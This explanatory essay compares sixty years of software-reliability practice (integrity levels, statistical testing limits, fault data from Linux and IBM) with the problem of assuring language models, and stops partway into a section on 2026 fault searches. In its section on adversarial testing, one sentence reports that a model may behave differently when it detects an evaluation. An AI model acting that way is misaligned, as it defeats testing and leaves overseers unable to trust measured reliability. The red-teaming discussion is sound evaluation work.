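# What the history of software reliability predicts about guaranteeing AI behavior

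## How software assurance is stated and measured

Software assurance is the work of giving people good grounds to rely on a program and stating how strong those grounds are. It developed around software that can kill people if it misbehaves, such as flight controls, railway signals and reactor shutdown systems, and now extends to artificial intelligence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that an AI system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. How much confidence is sufficient depends on how much harm a failure would do, so engineers try to quantify it. The confidence applies only within the defined scope, and this limit causes much of the difficulty in assuring software.

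Engineers have spent about sixty years learning how reliable large programs become and what it takes to demonstrate that reliability. Developers of language models and driving software now face the same problem with a different kind of system. Comparing the two requires defining a few terms.

### Faults and failures

A fault, also called a bug or defect, is a mistake in a program that can make it behave wrongly. A failure occurs when the running system does something that its specification or purpose forbids. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. A fault can remain in a program for decades without causing a failure, because only certain inputs trigger it.

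Defect density is the number of known faults per thousand lines of code, and failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour, per mile or per task. Failure rate can't be calculated from defect density alone, because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints figures that a researcher named Adams drew from problem reports on nine IBM products. In every product, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. The most troublesome faults, which would each cause one about every 19 months, made up no more than 1.1% of the total in any product.

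Suppose two hypothetical programs have 10,000 lines each. Program A contains 100 faults, each of which causes a failure about once in 5,000 years. Its defect density is 10 per thousand lines, and it fails about once in 50 years. Program B contains a single fault, for a density of 0.1 per thousand lines, but one input in a thousand triggers it. The program handles an input every minute, so it fails about every 17 hours. B fails about 26,000 times as often as A, although its defect density is a hundredth of A's.

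The software on the first flight of Ariane 5, on June 4, 1996, was a real example of program B. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016) describes the accident. The guidance software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format too small to hold it, and the computer shut down. The backup computer ran identical software and had already shut down for the same reason. About 39 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course and broke up. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, which had different requirements and a flight path that kept the number small enough to fit.

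A program's failure rate depends on its operational profile, the distribution of inputs it meets in real use. A software fault is deterministic, in that the same input under the same conditions produces the same failure every time. Engineers still describe software in probabilities because nobody knows when the next triggering input will arrive, and Littlewood argues that this uncertainty makes failure rates as appropriate for software as for parts that wear out. But because failure rates depend on the profile, they are hard to transfer between environments. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and Littlewood knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one.

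### Testing, operating experience and proof

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Engineers pick awkward inputs when they want to find faults, and draw inputs at random from the operational profile when they want to estimate a failure rate. Nuclear engineers used random inputs of this kind to test the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B reactor, which was required to fail at most once per 1,000 demands. Only simple systems can be tested on every input. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to aircraft makers, exhaustive testing of complex functions may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. Engineers therefore test complex systems on a sample of inputs, which can support a very low failure rate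 only if it is very large.

Operating experience is the record of a system already in use. It accumulates without anyone paying for tests, and the FAA accepts it if the applicant shows that it is valid for the new installation. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a typical client with 100 million logged hours of an operating system performing some function without failure. They accept the inference to future reliability only if every past failure was logged and the new inputs follow exactly the old distribution. In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode in which the critical function stops working. The old logs contain no such input, but a new installation might occasionally send it. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on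 satellite positioning at all, but it soon stopped working as intended after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Applied literally, the requirement for an identical input distribution would disqualify almost any service history, so in practice the dispute is over how much difference an assessor can tolerate.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a system meets its specification for every input the proof covers, including inputs that no tester would have thought of. The operating-system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert are the best-known programs with such proofs. A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes without proving: the specification, the model of the hardware, the proof checker and any unverified code. If one of these assumptions is false, the system can fail even though the proof is valid. For example, a proof that the number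 conversion in Ariane 5's software never overflows would have needed to assume a limit on the rocket's motion. If it had assumed Ariane 4's limit, the proof would have been valid but would not have saved Ariane 5. The accident investigators' recommendations included identifying every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it receives.

### Integrity levels

Safety standards turn "sufficient confidence" into target numbers. The general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Several industries have their own standards derived from it. IEC 61508 assigns each safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4, which sets the maximum tolerated rate of dangerous failure. The rate is measured per hour for a function that works continuously, such as speed control, and per demand for one that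 acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor shutdown.

| Grade | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous use) | Average running time between failures | Failures per demand (rare use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity level 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Integrity level 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Integrity level 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
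| Integrity level 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Aviation, catastrophic failure | 10⁻⁹ or less | 114,000 years or more | no per-demand figure |

The years come from dividing one by the hourly rate and then by the 8,760 hours in a year, which assumes a constant rate and a single unit that runs continuously. Program A above, with its 100 rare faults and one failure in 50 years, would be in level 1 if all its failures were dangerous. Levels 3 and 4 and the aviation figure count as ultra-high reliability, which means failure rates below about one in ten million per hour. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from the Copenhagen Metro, where door management is a level 3 function and the interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, is level 4.

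The aviation figure applies to what the FAA calls a catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Such a condition must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the number comes from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all systems together. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. For road vehicles, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a limit of one failure in 100 million driving hours.

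A limit of one occurrence per hundred thousand years of flight is much less cautious when applied to a whole fleet. Five thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulate 15 million hours annually. A failure condition exactly at the limit would then occur about once every 67 years in the fleet, and there may be a hundred such conditions.

For software, however, the integrity levels govern how strictly engineers must work, because, according to Carrone, nobody can show that a software-based system has met the hourly rates. Level 1 already requires documented and repeatable development, thorough verification and independent assessment, and each higher level adds to this. Good process raises confidence but does not establish that the program reaches the rate. Ladkin and Littlewood find this arrangement odd. They argue that a program that carries out a safety function inherits the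 function's reliability requirement, yet the standard does not require anyone to demonstrate that the program meets it. They think such demonstrations should be routine and know of very few. A claim that a program is "level 4" usually describes how people built it and gives little information about its observed failure rate.

The targets in the table come from the 2010 edition. Voting on a third edition of the standard's first part closed on November 13, 2026 (IEC, 2026).

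### What is different about a learned system

A learned system gets its behavior mainly from training on data rather than from instructions people wrote. Its developers write a fairly short program with adjustable numbers, often billions of them, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the outputs fit the data. Language models work this way, and so does the part of a driverless car that recognizes pedestrians.

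Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, observe that the typical accuracy target for AI models is 80 to 99%, which falls short of what integrity levels require. They are right, but accuracy is measured per decision, while the hourly scale measures dangerous failures per hour. A camera system that makes one decision a second with 99% accuracy will average 36 errors an hour, while level 4 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Comparing these numbers directly overstates the gap, because a single misread image rarely causes an accident if the next one is read correctly. The size of the gap depends on the rest of the system around the model.

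Four differences from written software matter more than any accuracy figure, because they affect which kinds of evidence are available at all.

Proving software correct requires a specification of what it must do, and even testing it requires some way to decide whether an output is a failure. Engineers can write a complete specification for a number conversion, but nobody has written one that defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian or which answers to a medical question are acceptable. Developers use labeled examples or human ratings instead, which establish correct behavior only for the cases they cover.

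When a written program fails, an engineer can usually trace the failure to particular lines. In a learned system, the lines only multiply and add, and the learned numbers determine the behavior. This makes some standard tools uninformative. Code coverage, for instance, measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, but almost any input to a neural network runs nearly all of its code, so full coverage is very weak evidence of thorough testing. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone cannot give very high confidence, and that classical assurance therefore depends on a thorough understanding of how critical components work inside. They note that the prevailing view is that such understanding is infeasible for machine learning.

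The number of possible color images of 1,000 by 600 pixels has more than four million digits, and a language model accepts nearly any text. Ordinary programs also have enormous input spaces, but their code often sorts inputs into groups that it treats alike, and a reader can see the boundaries between them. Nobody can read those boundaries in a learned system, so a correct answer on one image is weak evidence about another that looks almost the same. The operational profile is also harder to determine, since it may include whatever the public decides to type.

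Repairing a program can introduce new faults, and Littlewood advises cautious assessors to treat the repaired version as a new program whose record starts from zero. Software engineers can partly answer this concern by arguing that a change in one module leaves another untouched. That argument is harder to make for a trained model, because retraining can alter numbers throughout it at once. An improvement on one task may come with an unintended change on another, so evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one.

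### Two questions

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that the general principles for building dependable systems apply to AI just as they do to traditional software. Whether a particular technique applies depends on what it requires. Statistical testing treats a program as a closed box, so the arithmetic is the same whether people wrote the program or training produced it. Code review needs readable source code, and a proof of correctness needs a specification. For these methods, the record of ordinary software shows what engineers achieved with aids that learned systems lack. If sixty years of work on readable, specified programs did not deliver a given level of assurance, anyone promising that level for a learned system needs to explain what has replaced those aids. The level may still be achievable, because written programs fail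 when people misunderstand requirements or make coding mistakes, while learned systems fail for partly different reasons that the same methods may handle better.

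## Statistical theory: how much testing a reliability claim needs

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and testers run it on n inputs drawn independently from its operational profile. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If every test passes, the testers can rule out any value of p that would have made that result unlikely. Because e^(−3) is about 5%, a program with p = 3/n would pass all n tests only about one time in twenty, so n failure-free tests support a failure probability below about 3/n at 95% confidence. The same calculation with 1% gives a limit of about 4.6/n at 99% confidence.

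| Claimed failure probability | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence | Duration of the 99% series at one hour per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 5.3 years |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 530 years |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 530,000 years |

For a system that works continuously, Ladkin and Littlewood apply the same numbers to hours of operation, so the last column gives the running time a single copy would need. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, while showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. One failure during the series raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which may be acceptable, but repairing the program afterwards restarts the test count from zero.

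According to Littlewood, Sizewell B's protection software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts who weighed the evidence for licensing would support only one failure in 1,000. A re-examination of the whole plant's safety case showed that this was enough. Random testing of the software, on about 46,000 demands, came after licensing.

### Butler and Finelli's test durations

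Flight control has much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center worked out what it would take to test for those targets.

They start with a program that handles K inputs per hour, each of which causes a failure with the same small probability p. The chance of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). This is the binomial model, which also describes repeated coin tosses. For small p, this chance is almost equal to 1 − e^(−pKt), the exponential model that engineers use for the lifetimes of physical parts. The mean time to failure, 1/(pK) hours, is then the only number needed to describe the program's reliability.

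Their requirement is a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or a mean time to failure of 10 billion hours. That is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit of one in a billion per hour. If testers run several copies at once and replace any that fail, the expected wait for the first failure is the mean time to failure divided by the number of copies.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
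|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these times are too short for a sound decision. If testers stop at the first failure and set the test to wrongly reject a good system 5% of the time, it will accept a system ten times worse than required more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts the chance of accepting the bad system to about 1%, but takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli say fault-tolerant flight computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. Relaxing the target to the FAA's figure divides every duration by ten, but a test of ten copies that stops at the first failure would still take about 11,000 years.

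Running several separately written versions of a program and voting on their outputs would avoid the need for such long testing only if the versions failed independently. Testers would need just as long to establish that independence at the required level.

### Finding and fixing bugs along the way

Testers usually repair a program when it fails, so its reliability improves during testing. Reliability growth models fit a curve to that improvement and extrapolate it. The aim is to predict the final version's failure rate without testing that version from scratch. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a 1982 experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. Over six recorded stages of debugging, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to 0.00077. The points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with each repair cutting the failure probability to about a quarter of its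 previous value.

At ten inputs a second, a ten-hour flight contains 360,000 inputs. For the chance of failure per flight to be one in a billion, the failure probability per input must be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the straight line continues, the program reaches that level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would appear only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, and at a tenth of a second per input the testers would wait about 340,000 years to see it. For the experiment's other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

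This calculation favors growth models because it extends a line through six points across eleven orders of magnitude and assumes that every repair works. Littlewood uses the test record of a command and control system to show how quickly returns diminish in practice. The system's estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds, so an almost twelvefold increase in testing time improved reliability less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, while later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

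### What a clean record predicts

An operator often wants to know whether a system will run without failure through its next period of work. Littlewood cites a result from his 1993 paper with Strigini that a system that has run for t hours without failure has about an even chance of running another t hours without failure.

The argument is Bayesian: it starts from a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and updates it on the evidence. An assessor who knows almost nothing about the system might treat all failure rates as equally plausible. A system with failure rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), so t hours without failure make high rates much less plausible. Averaging over the updated distribution gives a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving s more hours, which is one half when s equals t. A system that has run for a year without failure has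 a 91% chance of surviving the next five weeks and a 9% chance of surviving the next ten years. To meet Butler and Finelli's requirement, the assessor would need to see about 10 billion hours without failure.

Assessors usually know more than this. They may have proofs about parts of the code, or years of records from other installations. But Bayesian inference needs a complete prior, and evidence rarely justifies one. For example, an assessor may have good reasons to be 90% sure that a program never fails, but no idea how to spread the other 10% over the possible failure rates.

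Conservative Bayesian inference addresses this by requiring only the probabilities that the assessor can defend. Many priors are consistent with those probabilities, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favorable result. Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive a general formula for this worst case in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. If the record contains no failures, the worst prior puts the doubtful 10% at a failure rate low enough to be consistent with that record but high enough to make future failures a concern.

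The table applies their formula to an assessor who has some confidence that the program never fails and assumes nothing about the rest. The first row gives the even-chance result for comparison.

| Prior confidence that the program never fails | Chance of handling as many demands again without failure | Clean demands needed before the next has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
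| None (all failure rates equally plausible) | 50% | 1 billion |
| 50% | at least 83% | 280 million |
| 90% | at least 97% | 39 million |
| 99% | at least 99.7% | 3.7 million |

Being 90% sure beforehand reduces the testing about 25-fold, to 39 million hours, which is still about 4,500 years for a single copy. The 90% also needs to be justified, and testing cannot do that at this level. Littlewood regards a good development process as only weak evidence of a program's reliability, because there is little data connecting the two and individual projects vary around any average.

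The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the conservative answer considerably. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes an extreme case in which, when prior evidence is weak and outcomes may be correlated, a cautious assessor's confidence can eventually fall as failure-free runs accumulate. A program slightly worse than the limit could also produce a long run of successes if its tests tend to succeed together.

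### The exception: few demands and fast tests

Butler and Finelli identify one kind of system in which testers can measure even ultra-high reliability, namely one that receives few inputs in service. The expected test time is the number of inputs per mission, divided by the tolerated failure probability and multiplied by the time per test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. The time falls to 32 years for one input an hour, 16 months for one a day, and 16 days for one a month.

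They did not expect this to help much, because flight-control software can't be slowed down, slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone has to check every answer. Testing faster than real time helps less with growth models. For a system that receives one input a minute and is tested a thousand times faster than real time, it would still take 42 years to find the last bug that must be found in the Nagel and Skrivan program.

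Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic. At Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, he had built an automated test environment for a control algorithm already in service, which ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. At that speed, a 32-core machine completes the 4.6 million tests for a one-in-a-million claim in under eight minutes, and the 4.6 billion tests for a one-in-a-billion claim in about five days. The same machine could test some programs on every possible input. A program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and testing them all would take under four hours.

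Ashmore also explains why even a rough figure is useful. Safety engineers often give software an implausibly low failure rate in their calculations, such as 10⁻³¹. Suppose a program and a mechanical part back each other up, the mechanical part fails with probability one in 100, and a separate component that can cause the same accident fails with probability one in 100,000. With the implausible figure, the separate component appears to be the main risk, so the engineers plan to improve it. But if the program's failure probability is really one in 100, the backed-up pair fails with probability one in 10,000, assuming independence, which makes it ten times as likely to fail as the separate component.

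Ashmore's reply is correct for the systems it describes, and it doesn't contradict Butler and Finelli, because he measures failures per demand while they measure failures per hour of continuous operation. A program that fails on one input in a million and receives ten inputs a second fails about every 28 hours. Ashmore accepts that the same rule would require millions of hours of testing for real-time software, which he considers barely plausible. His tests also used an executable formal specification to check each answer, and this checking took most of the computing time.

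### Applying the theory to a language model

A language model that answers separate questions is more like Ashmore's algorithm than like a flight computer, because each question is one demand and a fresh session clears the memory of the last one. Testers can also run thousands of copies in parallel. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of nine school-mathematics problems, with known correct answers. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per test, the 4.6 million tests needed to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million would cost $4,600. Much of what language models do therefore falls under the exception that Butler and Finelli considered marginal.

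Companies deploy these models at a scale where a failure rate of one in a million still means many failures. Over a billion tasks, it gives a thousand. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a billion would take 3 billion failure-free tests, three times the number of tasks. By the t/(t + s) formula, a model that has passed 3 million tests, with no other evidence in its favor, has a 0.3% chance of completing a billion tasks without a failure. Most users would tolerate a thousand wrong sums but not a thousand dangerous drug doses, so whether a thousand failures are acceptable depends on what they are.

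These figures also depend on the assumptions behind the 3/n rule. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) compares reliability estimates for systems ranging from a coin toss to a language-model service, and concludes that the concepts of software reliability carry over but the modeling becomes much harder.

#### A fixed operational profile

The rule requires test inputs that follow the operational profile, which for a general-purpose model differs from one user to the next. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) included two reading-comprehension test sets. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. A user with 90% of questions like those in the easier set and 10% like those in the harder set would get about 87% correct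 answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. Zhao also cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of prompts, but not their meaning, moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

A mismatch between test inputs and real ones can invalidate a bound. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 10 million of the test inputs but one in 1,000 of the real ones. A series of 3 million tests has a 74% chance of missing it. The testers would then claim a failure rate below one in a million, when the real rate is a thousand times higher.

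Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found a similar mismatch in safety testing. The prompts in two widely used sets of harmful requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries. The sets can still be useful, because their designers wanted to imitate attackers, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with. But a clean result on these sets doesn't put a bound on failures in ordinary use without a further argument connecting the test prompts to that use.

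#### A reliable judge of each answer

Ladkin and Littlewood require testers to detect every failure and raise no false alarms. Testers can come close to this for arithmetic, where a program can compare each answer with the correct one. For advice or long documents, they need human reviewers or a second language model. Human reviewers miss some failures. Zhao cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which participants overlooked some of a model's errors, particularly on difficult questions.

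Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relation between the true failure rate and the rate that an imperfect judge reports:

reported rate = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true rate

Suppose a judge detects 95% of failures and wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000. If the true failure rate is one in a million, a million tests will produce about 1,000 false alarms and one real failure. If the true rate is ten times higher, the total number of flagged answers rises only to about 1,010, an increase well within chance variation.

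People can recheck a thousand flagged answers, so false alarms mostly add work. Missed failures are more serious because they are never flagged for rechecking. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the bound on the failure rate doubles, but if it misses one kind entirely, the tests give no bound for that kind. Feng and colleagues estimate a judge's error rates from a small set of answers that people have labeled. Estimating how often the judge catches failures requires real failures, and a model that fails once in a million answers produces very few. Their main example uses 100 human labels and a tolerated failure rate of 25%, far above the rates that count as ultra-high reliability.

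#### Independent tests

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that fails on one variant is likely to fail on others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the actual number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the effective number, where m is the size of each group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 3 million tests carry about as much information as 880,000 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but with these values it reduces the effective number of tests by only a factor of three or four.

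Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures when the same prompt is repeated under fixed settings, and warns against relying on three or fewer samples per prompt. Testers therefore need to sample a particular prompt repeatedly before claiming that a model handles it safely. To estimate an average failure rate, they need only one answer to each of many fresh prompts.

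Long tasks are harder to test. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that begin in a new session, because earlier steps affect later ones when a model keeps a memory or uses tools. Testers could treat a whole agent task as one demand, as Ladkin and Littlewood do for programs that reset after each cycle, but each test then takes much longer. If a task takes an hour, 4.6 million tests take 4.6 million machine-hours. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would finish in 19 days, but someone would still have to judge 4.6 million completed tasks.

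#### No adversary choosing the inputs

A failure rate is an average over the operational profile. An attacker who finds one input that causes a failure can send it every time, however rare it is in ordinary use, so a bound of one in a million offers no protection against such an attacker.

Companies therefore test models with deliberately harmful requests, but the usual test sets are small. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the result supports a harm rate below 0.57%, or one in 174, at 95% confidence. The largest of the eight sets she examined has 2,100 prompts and supports one in 701. Supporting a rate of one in 1,000 would take 2,995 prompts. These bounds are useful for common kinds of harm, but they apply only to prompts like those in the set, and attackers look for different ones.

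Skilled attackers can provide better evidence per test. Suppose a team's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Kaur estimates that a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts to change the odds as much if it had to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. A team can learn its real success rates only by attacking models whose safety it already knows. The whole campaign counts as one test, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the model's last answer.

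Kaur also points out that a model may behave differently when it detects an evaluation. Its failure probability in testing would then differ from its failure probability in use, and running more tests that the model can recognize would not correct the error.

#### An unchanged model

Changes other than retraining can also make old test results doubtful. Zhao counts the system prompt, retrieved documents, filters and request routing as part of the tested version of a language-model service, along with the model itself. Any of these can change without the user noticing. He cites Chen and colleagues, who found substantial differences in behavior between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

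This assumption is easier to satisfy than the others. If the tests run automatically, a developer can repeat all 4.6 million for each release. Makers of flight computers could never do this, because their tests would take centuries. Zhao suggests running the full set of tests after important changes and monitoring more lightly in between.

He also gives an example of a claim that states its conditions. It covers one version of a customer-support assistant, a specified population of customers and one billing dispute at a time. The company accepts that version, for a limited period, only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%. The threshold is hypothetical, but by the 3/n rule, meeting it would take about 120 independent conversations representative of those customers' disputes, with no serious failures and reviewers who would have recognized one.

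## Field records: defects in large codebases after years of use and testing

The arithmetic of testing shows how much evidence a reliability claim needs, but not how many faults real programs contain after release. Engineers have estimated that number from customers' reports, developers' records and automatic checks of source code. In 2026 they gained a much stronger method, AI models, which found thousands of faults in software that people had used and tested for years.

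### Faults per thousand lines

In 2004, four specialists in critical software agreed that good practice delivers programs with fewer than one fault per thousand lines. One of them, Ladkin, lists this figure in *Taking Software Seriously* (2005) with the best results he knew of, from the company Praxis High Integrity Systems. The table also includes a figure for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

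| Software | Faults per thousand lines | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Good practice in 2004 | under 1 | Agreement among four specialists |
| C programs written to Les Hatton's strict rules | 0.24 | Executable lines only |
| Praxis, helicopter-landing system for ships, 1997 | 0.22 | 27,000 lines, including comments |
| Praxis, Mondex smart card, 1999 | 0.04 | 100,000 lines, including comments |
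| Linux kernel, version 2.4.1, 2001 | 0.37 | 1.6 million lines, including comments; twelve kinds of fault only |

At these densities, the helicopter system had about six known faults and the smart card about four.

Linux seems to have fewer faults per line than code written with ordinary good practice, but the measured rate leaves out most kinds of fault. *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors*, by Chou, Yang and colleagues, reports 586 faults in version 2.4.1 of the kernel, or 0.37 per thousand lines. Twelve automatic checkers found the faults, and the researchers confirmed them by hand. Each checker looked for violations of one rule, such as releasing every acquired lock or not using memory after freeing it. The count excludes faults such as wrong formulas and badly designed features, because no checker looked for them.

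The other figures depend on how much people used the software. A fault enters the record only when someone notices it, so a program that few people run can have a low recorded defect density even if it has many faults. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, complains that most published fault data includes no measure of usage. The number of faults found also depends on what users do with the program. In an experiment described on his blog, Shape of Code, changing the random seed altered the number of faults detected by 10 to 20%, while changing the distribution of test inputs altered it much more.

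Even within a single product, modules with a higher defect density before release can have fewer faults in operation. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes a study of two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that later showed almost no faults in operation. The likely reason is that testers had worked hardest on those modules and removed their faults, while modules with few known faults had had little testing. Nobody had recorded testing effort, so the researchers couldn't check this.

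Chou and colleagues partly avoided these problems by applying the same checks everywhere and dividing the number of faults by the number of places where a programmer could have made that mistake. Device drivers, the parts of the kernel that control hardware, had error rates up to seven times higher than the rest. The researchers point out that this measure can make code with fewer faults look worse. Code with two risky operations, one of them unchecked, has an error rate of 50%, while code that does the same job with 100 risky operations, ten of them unchecked, has a rate of 10% despite containing ten times as many faults.

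### How long faults survive

The researchers used the same checkers to follow each fault through 21 versions of Linux released over seven years. Faults lasted 1.8 years on average, and half were gone after about 15 months. Nearly half of the faults in this calculation were still present in the last version, so the researchers used a statistical method that medical studies apply to patients who are still alive when a study ends. They had also shortened some lifetimes by sending developers several hundred reports, and correcting for this raised the average to 2.5 years.

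These lifetimes are for fairly simple mistakes that a program can recognize from the source code. Subtler faults may last much longer, but the study could not measure them.

Other researchers later repeated the experiment on every version of Linux 2.6, released between 2003 and 2011. The kernel more than doubled in size, while the number of faults per line fell. The first study had prompted a great deal of work on driver reliability, and drivers were no longer the worst part of the kernel. So developers can reduce a kind of fault substantially once they know how to look for it. These counts don't show whether faults outside the checkers' rules also became less common.

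### Why most faults cause few failures

The best evidence on how often individual faults cause trouble is still Adams's analysis of IBM products, based on customers' reports from 1975 to 1980. Jones explains that IBM charged customers by machine usage, so it knew how long its products had run. He calls the data set tiny, but it is one of the few public ones that include usage.

A third of the faults would each cause a failure on a single machine only about once in 5,000 years. Customers report these faults only because many machines run the same product. On 1,000 machines, one such fault causes a failure about every five years.

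A hypothetical program with 1,000 faults shows what this spread means for repairs. The shares of the rarest and the most troublesome faults roughly follow Adams's figures, and the two groups in between are invented. Suppose customers run the program for a total of 100 machine-years, such as 100 machines for one year, and the developer perfectly repairs every fault the first time it causes a failure.

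| Each fault causes a failure once in | Faults at release | Failures per machine-year at release | Faults left after 100 machine-years | Failures per machine-year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 months | 10 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 years | 150 | 3.0 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 500 years | 500 | 1.0 | 409 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 years | 340 | 0.07 | 333 | 0.07 |
| All faults | 1,000 | 10.4 | about 760 | 1.3 |

The repairs remove 88% of the failures but only 24% of the faults. A customer who used to see a failure every five weeks now sees one about every nine months, and could reasonably conclude that the program has almost no faults left. After 1,000 machine-years, the program would fail about once every five years and still contain about 350 faults.

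The third in Adams's data is a share of the faults, but Ladkin treats it as a share of the failures. He therefore reaches a gloomier conclusion, that statistical testing can find only the faults behind two-thirds of the failures because the other third are too rare to appear. In the example, the rarest 340 faults cause less than 1% of the failures at release, so a user who cares only about ordinary reliability can mostly ignore them.

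Adams thought customers could leave many faults alone. Most of the benefit of preventive repair came from fixing a small number of troublesome faults that appeared early in a product's life, and repairs also introduced new mistakes. He therefore thought that after a product had accumulated some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer would usually do better to wait for a fault to cause a problem than to install every available fix. That advice assumes that failures happen by chance, and it is much less safe if someone is looking for the remaining faults to trigger them.

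### The searches of 2026

Software developers could already look for such faults automatically by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for important open-source projects. Code that has been fuzzed for years should contain few faults that random inputs can easily trigger.

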